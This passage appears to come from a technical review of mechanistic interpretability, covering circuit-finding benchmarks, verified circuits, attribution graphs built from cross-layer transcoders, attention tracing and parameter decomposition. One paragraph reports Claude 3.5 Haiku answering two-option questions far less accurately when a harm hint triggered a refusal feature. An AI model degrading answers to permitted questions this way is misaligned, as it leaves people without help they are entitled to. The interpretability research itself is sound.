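Surprisingly, exact patching often did worse than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suspect this is partly because it was so slow that they used fewer prompts, and partly because it tests each edge alone. But testing edges alone can't fully explain the result, because EAP also scores edges separately, and the learned mask, which considers them together, didn't perform best. Methods that select whole nodes did poorly because keeping a node counts as keeping every edge that leaves it.

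*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. This gave a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD on the name task was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, but on multiple choice in Llama 3.1 it was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of separate edges. This worked well on the name task in GPT-2 small (CMD 0.02) but poorly in Qwen 2.5 (0.57).

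In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, while the runner-up scored 1.95. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves point out that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. Half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, and circuits that large are hardly useful as explanations.

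An October 2026 paper, *Slaying the Hydra*, shows how much the choice of score matters. Its method, JuntaLearner, searches for sets of parts that do the most damage when patched together, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks from the benchmark, its circuits had an average CMD of about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for those from Matryoshka attribution. By CPR, Matryoshka attribution was ahead, mostly because its circuits outperformed the model. (Both sets of circuits were made of nodes, so these figures aren't comparable with the table.)

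The same paper also found that taking account of interactions made little difference on average. On five tasks in three models, the researchers compared JuntaLearner with a simpler method, which patches one attention head at a time and ranks the heads by their effect. They scored each method on how much damage removing its circuits did, with extra weight on small circuits. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 and the simpler method 0.64. Both scored 0.59 on faithfulness. JuntaLearner was faster on Llama 3.1 8B, where it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head took 97. The researchers also checked whether removing a circuit for one task harmed the others. For several methods, including Matryoshka attribution, in at least one case it harmed the other tasks more on average than the intended one.

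### Circuits with guarantees

All of these methods test circuits on a limited number of inputs, so they can miss errors on other inputs. Suppose a network computes x + ReLU(x − 1) and the proposed circuit is just x. The two agree exactly at x = 0.9 but differ by 0.1 at x = 1.1. A search that only tried x = 0.9 would not detect the difference.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026) describes a way to prove that a circuit's output stays within δ of the network's output over a continuous range of inputs or replacement activations. The input range contains every image that can be made by changing each pixel of a few chosen images by up to ε. The first guarantee covers every image in that range, with the parts outside the circuit fixed at zero. The second covers only the original images, but the parts outside the circuit may take any activations they would have on some input in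 the range.

To prove this, the researchers use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. In the example, if x is between 0.7 and 1.1, then x − 1 is between −0.3 and 0.1, so ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 0.1. The circuit's output is therefore within 0.1 of the network's throughout the range, which the verifier can prove without sampling. For larger networks, the limits may be too loose to settle the question, in which case the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases.

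A verifier normally examines one network, so the researchers join the full network and the circuit into a larger one. For the guarantee about inputs, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier checks how much their outputs can differ. For the guarantee about replacement values, each half receives its own image, and the full network supplies the activations for the parts missing from the circuit. Like ACDC, the search tries removing one part at a time, but it removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still meets the guarantee.

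The researchers tried this on four small image networks. They used neurons as the parts for handwritten digits and convolutional filters as the parts for the others. The table compares ordinary circuits, tested only on the chosen images, with circuits certified over a range of inputs. Searches for ordinary circuits took less than a second on average.

| Images | Parts in network | Parts in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that held over the range | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify |
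|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

A few extra parts were therefore enough to turn fragile circuits into certified ones. But the ranges are narrow. When ε for handwritten digits was increased from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to almost 29 of the 31 neurons, so it barely simplified the network. For CIFAR-10, the guarantees for replacement values took 90 minutes per circuit to compute, and the circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

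The tolerance δ is also fairly loose. For digits and CIFAR-10, the logit of the correct class could differ by up to 2, which may be enough to change the network's answer. For digits, the researchers also tried requiring the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up. Under that requirement, 73 percent of ordinary circuits held over the range, and certified circuits needed about 12 neurons instead of 5.

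Verification can also help find a smallest circuit. Suppose removing A breaks the network, and so does removing B and C together. If adding parts never makes a good circuit bad, every good circuit must contain A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two parts. By collecting more sets like these, the researchers calculated a minimum size for circuits in the digit network, and some of the circuits from the simpler search were that small. They proved that this assumption holds if a circuit has both guarantees and the removed parts can take any combination of their possible activations. Real networks will rarely meet the second condition exactly, since even two identical neurons violate it.

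The main obstacle is scale, and the researchers acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. They gave the verifier up to 45 seconds for each question. At that rate, testing every edge of GPT-2 small once would take six days, even if the questions were no harder than those about a network with 72 filters, and they would be much harder.

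## Graphs of learned features

An automated search can show that a head or an MLP belongs to a circuit, but not what it contributes. To learn that, researchers need smaller units with recognisable meanings. Many train a second network to imitate parts of the original with units that are easier to interpret, then trace pathways through the imitation. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the best-known version of this method in March 2025. The main difficulty is showing that the original network uses the same pathways as the imitation.

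### Imitating the MLPs

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. An SAE doesn't describe how the next MLP transforms those activations, so anyone tracing a pathway from one SAE feature to another still has to account for the MLP's nonlinearity.

A transcoder avoids this by learning to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but training penalises it for using more than a few at a time. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it. The strength of the direct connection between two features in different layers is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

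Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to the outputs of later layers as well as their own. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's features are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗxₗ)

where the rows of Wₗ are the encoder vectors. JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output yₗ adds up what the features of layer l and all earlier layers write there:

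ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here Dₖₗ contains the decoder vectors with which features in layer k write to layer l. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₗᵢ‖ · aₗᵢ)

where dₗᵢ is a single long vector made of all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer l. The first sum is the error in imitating the MLPs. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second sum works roughly as a count of active features, and λ determines how much each one costs.

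Training a CLT takes a lot of compute, but researchers only have to do it once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a chip commonly used to train AI models.

### An exact match that proves little

Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's estimate of it gives a replacement model. The researchers built one for an 18-layer language model and tested it on varied text, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 50 percent of the time. They also trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable Anthropic model. The table describes the largest CLT for each model.

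| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average reconstruction error (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

A 50 percent match is too low for the replacement model to stand in for the original. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so they build up. When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they therefore use a local replacement model. They record the error yₗ − ŷₗ at each layer and token position and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.

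The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, but this isn't evidence that the CLT is good. A CLT with random weights would also match exactly, because the added error terms would make up for whatever it got wrong. The important measures are how much of the output comes from features rather than error terms, and whether the two models still agree after an intervention.

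### Edges and total influence

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model computes its prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions has a node for each.

An edge measures how much a source s directly contributes to a target t. With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between two features is linear, so the edge is simply

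Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is a virtual weight. To calculate the virtual weight, take the vector that s writes at each layer before t, follow it along every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, and take the dot product with t's encoder vector. Then add up the results. Suppose s has an activation of 4 and writes to two layers before t, with dot products of 0.3 and 0.2. If both features are at the same position and no head contributes, wₛₜ is 0.5 and the edge is 2.

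The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before JumpReLU, much as the paths in a path sum add up to an output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

Most nodes affect the output through other nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues also calculate each node's total influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum for all edges into the same target. This gives a matrix A in which the entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes from s. The entries of A² add up the products of shares along all two-edge paths, those of A³ do the same for three-edge paths, and so on. Total influence is

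B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The formula works because the graph has no loops, so every path ends and some power Aⁿ⁺¹ is zero. Multiplying I + A + … + Aⁿ by I − A then leaves only I, so the sum is the inverse of I − A. Subtracting I removes the zero-length paths from each node to itself.

In an example graph, a token e activates a feature f, f activates a feature g, and g raises the logit y. An error node inhibits g, and a direct edge runs from e to y.

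| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| e → f | 2 | 1 |
| f → g | 3 | 0.75 |
| error → g | −1 | 0.25 |
| g → y | 6 | 0.75 |
| e → y | 2 | 0.25 |

The influence of e on y is 0.25 along the direct edge plus 1 × 0.75 × 0.75 through the two features, for a total of about 0.81. The error node accounts for the other 0.19.

Taking absolute values prevents paths with opposite signs from cancelling. In the earlier ReLU network with two inputs, the paths from x₁ contributed 3 and −3, so x₁ seemed not to matter. Total influence gives x₁ a 75 percent share, but setting x₁ to 0 halved the output, so this share doesn't measure the size of its effect either.

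Two scores summarise how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. In the example, the replacement score is 0.81 and the completeness score is about 0.92. Completeness is more lenient because an error node that feeds into g lowers only the share for g, while the replacement score also counts the error's influence on the output through g.

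Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rank the nodes by influence on the logits and keep the top ones that together account for 80 percent of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges that make up 98 percent of the total score. Pruning leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges. The researchers say they chose these thresholds by hand. In one graph, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while keeping 95 percent of the influence left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

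### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". That makes NDAG, an acronym for an organisation that doesn't exist, so the model can't have memorised it. The pruned graph shows roughly these steps:

1. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features at their own positions. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts.
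2. Attention heads carry information from these positions to the end of the prompt. There it activates features that promote a letter in a particular place, such as D in first place or A in second.
3. The features for D and A activate features for "say DA_", and these, together with features for the final G, activate features for "say DAG".
4. The "say DAG" features raise the logit of "DAG". The earlier groups also raise it directly, and so do features that detect an acronym in progress.

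The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

The researchers grouped the features by hand into supernodes. The three "Digital" features differ in other contexts, but only the word's initial D matters here. To test the graph, they reversed the sign of every activation in one supernode at a time and ran the original model with each change. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed "say DA_".

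Some of this agreement was almost inevitable, because the experiments keep attention frozen, and changing one feature then changes the features it directly feeds by nearly the amount the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the effects further along the pathway as the real test. For each supernode, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the logit, and "say _A" had only a minor effect until they multiplied its activation by −5. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the order and direction of the steps than for their exact sizes.

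Addition is a clearer case of separate pathways. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one set of paths that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the tens digit but added 9 and 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9 in 59, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 in the same way would have given 92.

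The last-digit pathway needs an intermediate step, which the graph also shows. One might expect a single feature to read both numbers and detect every pair with a given sum. But a feature's input is a weighted sum, so if f(a, b) is its input for the numbers a and b,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't be active only for sums of 5. The model first uses features that detect particular combinations, such as numbers ending in 6 and 9, and then combines these into features for sums ending in 5.

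### How well the graphs predict interventions

To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. The graphs therefore rank effects fairly well, but a Spearman correlation compares only order, so this doesn't show that they predict how large the effects are. A feature's total influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the logits did.

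The local replacement model matches the original less well as the effects of a change pass through more layers. The researchers made the same changes in both models and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes was about 0.8 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction), and the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes came to differ enormously. Larger CLTs matched the sizes less well, even though they reconstructed the activations better. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation partly causes this, since the original model would have rescaled the stream after each change.

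CLTs also compared well with a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer. For one prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the graph from ordinary transcoders, and the completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78. For another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the original model may still use the longer paths.

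### What a graph can get wrong

A CLT can reproduce every MLP output perfectly and still work differently from the model. Suppose the first MLP computes m₁ = ReLU(x), and the second reads m₁ and computes m₂ = ReLU(m₁). A CLT can match both outputs for every x with a single feature that reads x and writes ReLU(x) to both layers. But if x = 2 and we set m₁ to 0, the real m₂ drops to 0 while the CLT's m₂ stays at 2. Ablating the feature wouldn't reveal this difference, because that removes its output from both layers at once.

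Something similar may happen with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders show a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. They also show some Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The CLT replaces the whole Copenhagen chain with features in the first layer. This makes the graph much simpler but hides the interaction between the Copenhagen and Denmark features. If the original model works as the ordinary transcoders show, Ameisen and colleagues say, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here, meaning it gets the output right but the computation wrong.

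Error nodes can leave the beginning of a pathway unexplained. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and it refused. The graph contains features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so it can't show what triggered the refusal. Text with scrambled spelling was probably rare in the CLT's training data.

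Inactive features can also matter, but a graph of active features leaves them out. In Haiku, features for known people suppress features that mean "can't answer", and the model answers because those features are off. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Features can be too specific as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger CLTs produced narrower features. Grouping features into supernodes helps, but a person has to decide which features belong together.

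One graph covers only one prompt. To describe the model in general, researchers would like to read the virtual weights directly, because the part that doesn't pass through attention is the same for every input. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so practically every feature has some connection to every later one. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections "interference weights" when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In the 18-layer model, even many of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

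One remedy is to multiply the virtual weight Vₛₜ by a measure of how often its features are active together:

Vₛₜ · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is an average over many tokens. If two features are never active together, the result is zero however large Vₛₜ is. This makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it goes wrong with inhibition. If s always prevents t from becoming active, the two are never active together, and the formula discards a connection that does important work. Turner and colleagues study the problem in a one-layer transformer, where they score each weight by the size of its effect on the output and by how much it helps.

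### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing attention can make a graph almost useless. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to add this information. It extends the earlier expansion of attention scores from heads to features. If the stream x at the attending position and the stream x′ at the other position are each a sum of features, the score xᵀQᵀKx′ becomes a sum over pairs:

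Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢa′ⱼ · vᵢᵀQᵀKvⱼ + terms for biases and errors

where vᵢ is the vector of feature i, and aᵢ and a′ⱼ are activations at the two positions. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

The researchers also need to know which heads are responsible for an edge in the graph. Between distant layers, information can pass through any sequence of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, so an edge passes through at most one head at a time. The contribution of head h to the edge from s to t is

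aₛaₜ · (vₜᵀOʰVʰvₛ) · Aʰ

where Aʰ is the head's attention from t's position to s's. The price is that they have to use SAEs instead of transcoders. An edge that passes through an MLP is then no longer linear, and may hold only for the prompt in question.

The method found two stages in the Aunt Sally prompt. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to a title in front of a name and carry over the information that it was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads match features for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on 3 to 10 percent of all heads. Holding the other heads' attention fixed more than halved the number needed, so self-repair was probably occurring.

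The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. Adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

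Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to lower attention to the correct option. Suppressing this refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent. This result covers the whole set of questions, so it is better evidence than an intervention on a single prompt.

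A position with a high attention score may still receive little attention if another position scores higher, and the method does not automatically identify the features that kept attention away from other positions. Error terms still interrupt the trace. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to options with "correct answer" features, but errors hid much of how the model had determined which option was correct.

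### Checking the method on a known circuit

Researchers can test the method on a behaviour they have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

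Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active per token. Its token accuracy was 59 percent. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the strongest edges to the top ten logits, and measured how each feature affected every possible end year for every possible start year.

Several features did promote larger numbers, but they looked different from Hanna's neurons. The feature with the strongest influence on the prediction "18" promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the start year was 1711. A third, which ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of contrasting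 pairs, such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire regards the result as support for CLTs, since the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments used to find the original circuit. But the method recovered the behaviour more clearly than the mechanism. The analysis used features selected from one prompt, which may explain why some were so narrow, and measured their direct effects on the logits without intervening on them. The original circuit is also a questionable standard for comparison, since it failed Shi and colleagues' tests.

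### Are learned features necessary?

Replacing the MLPs makes sense only if tracing the model's own neurons works less well. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues at Transluce reported that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Measuring neurons inside the MLP instead of the MLP's output made circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. Neurons were still slightly behind SAE features until a better attribution method closed the gap.

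This method, called RelP, scores a neuron v by

(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where x and x′ are the original and altered prompts, and m is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. The formula is the same as in attribution patching, but RelP calculates the gradient with attention, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity held fixed. Where two quantities a and b are multiplied together, it also halves the gradient. Otherwise, each would get credit for the whole product and the total would be 2ab. With the halving, each gets ab/2. Golden's analysis of Llama assigned such a product to only one of its factors, so equal shares are a reasonable convention, but they are still a convention.

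The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four kinds of subject–verb agreement and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. With mean ablation, around 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those 200 reduced the model's performance almost as much as ablating every neuron. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten and gave worse results in almost all the comparisons.

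The edges were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. Pruned CLT graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so circuits from either approach need further work before anyone can read them.

Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study that Anthropic had done with a CLT. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They traced this in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, found 257 neurons, and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the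 model name the capital of another state. Changing the activations of the sixth group, "state", did not have the expected effect. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that neurons can reveal intermediate steps. The evidence that they do so as well as a CLT is weaker, because the numerical comparison was with SAEs and covered only short, formulaic sentences. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the tidy groups don't show how easy the other 234 would be to interpret.

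Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons on all their measures. But they selected neurons by discarding weak activations, and a strongly active neuron doesn't necessarily affect the output. Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier study didn't report what happens when the same gradient-based tracing is applied to neurons. Its results therefore don't settle whether learned features are worth training.

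The case for neurons has since become stronger. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Predicting activations token by token is harder. Simulating a neuron from its description reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating it, but only where its activation was strong. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so their graphs need no error nodes and can't describe an imitation that works differently from the model. Decomposing the model's weights has the same advantage. But RelP still freezes attention, so a graph of neurons also fails to explain why information moved from one position to another.

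### From research programme to tool

Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs in May 2025 and, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), presented it as a way for anyone to trace circuits in open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes versions by several groups, for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, wanted to describe a model in terms of parts and connections that make sense and hold for every input, and said that graphs for single prompts fell short of this.

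Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither change shows that attribution graphs are wrong, and Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change to the growing need for interpretability in current safety work.

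## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Transcoders can misrepresent how a network computes its output, and a single neuron can be part of several unrelated pathways. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into a sum of components, each meant to implement one mechanism. It looks for a decomposition in which the network needs only a few components for any one input.

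A component can be smaller than a neuron or spread across several. Take the two neurons that store three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The weights leading into them form a matrix with two rows and three columns, one column per feature. This matrix is the sum of three components, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is present, the other two columns are multiplied by zero, so removing them doesn't change the output. Older methods such as singular value decomposition find at most two components here, because the matrix has only two rows.

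### Four demands on the components

A set of weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for the sum that gives the shortest description of the mechanisms a network uses on each input. They set three requirements for this sum, and later work added a fourth.

The components must add up to the original weights, because otherwise training could produce a different network with the same outputs.

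The network should need as few components as possible on any one input. Otherwise, almost any division of the weights would qualify, including one component per weight.

Each component has to be simple. If it didn't, the whole network could count as one component, and the decomposition would explain nothing.

The fourth demand is that the components an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, not only all at once. Suppose a network computes y = 2x with a single weight of 2, and someone splits that weight into components of 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 2. Supposedly, the network needs only the first when x is positive and only the second when x is negative. If we keep the needed component and remove the other two, the output is always right. But the network has one mechanism, not two, and we can see the mistake by removing only the −2, which makes the weight 4 and doubles the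 output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which every training example has its own component and one last component makes the total equal the network's weights. This is a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network. The fourth demand rules it out and also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components is enough for one input and another set for a second, both sets together should work for both inputs, because the extra components do no harm. Faithfulness scores for circuits usually come from a single test, in which everything outside the circuit is removed.

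### Choosing components by attribution

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up the components with the largest estimated effects, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. Another loss keeps the sum of all components close to the original weights.

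A third loss makes the active components simple. Braun and colleagues wanted components with low rank, meaning that their matrices use few independent directions, in as few layers as possible. Training can't minimise rank directly, so they minimised Σ|λ|ᵖ, where the λ are the strengths of those directions (the singular values) and p is less than 1.

They tested APD on three kinds of toy network for which they thought they knew the right answer. The first stores 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 40 features in 10. APD found a component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but they were about 11 and 6 percent too short. The second network uses 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). APD found one component per function, each spread over several neurons. In the third network, the 50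 neurons are split between two layers. The components correctly spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than in the second network.

APD is hard to use on anything larger. Each component takes as much memory as the entire network, and researchers have to guess in advance how many components an input needs. The method also relies on gradient-based estimates, whose errors carry over into its results.

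### Learning what can be removed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed both the components and the way of choosing them. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. For an input vector a, it contributes U_c multiplied by the number V_c·a. Storing these two vectors takes far less memory than storing a copy of the network. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which superposition requires.

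SPD replaces the gradient scores with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output. If g is 1, it shouldn't. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs, so a small network learns to predict g for each subcomponent. During training, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

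m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0.6 gets a mask between 0.6 and 1, and one with g = 0 can get any mask at all.

Two losses then have opposite effects on g. One penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original output, which raises g wherever removal does damage. The other penalises large values of g, which keeps the predictor from rating everything as important. The first loss penalises the false decomposition of y = 2x because, for positive x, the masked weight is 2 + 2r₂ − 2r₃, which can be anything from 0 to 4 and equals the correct value of 2 only when the two random numbers are equal.

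SPD recovered the stored features with the right directions and with lengths within about 3 percent of the true ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an extra matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged. A transcoder could describe such a matrix with more and more features, each narrower than the last. SPD used two of its 20 available subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to the matrix. APD failed on this network.

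The two methods disagreed about the matrix that leads out of the neurons in the toy network with 100 functions, so the right answer is less certain than the researchers had assumed. APD divided the matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that nearly all switch on together, so they amount to one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a badly chosen setting. SPD also splits the matrix into about 100 pieces if the penalty on g is too high, but the reconstruction error then rises.

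### From toy networks to transformers

In SPD, the predictor for each subcomponent receives only how strongly that subcomponent responds at one position, which doesn't work well for text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If the predictor receives the same input for both instances of "bank", it has to give them the same importance, although the second probably matters more after "manager". They added a small attention network so that the predictor can use the other tokens.

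They first decomposed a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to find an earlier marker token and repeat whatever followed it. SPD recovered the two steps of an induction circuit, using one subcomponent in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's value matrix needed about five at a time, presumably because one direction can't distinguish 128 possible tokens. The first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original model's.

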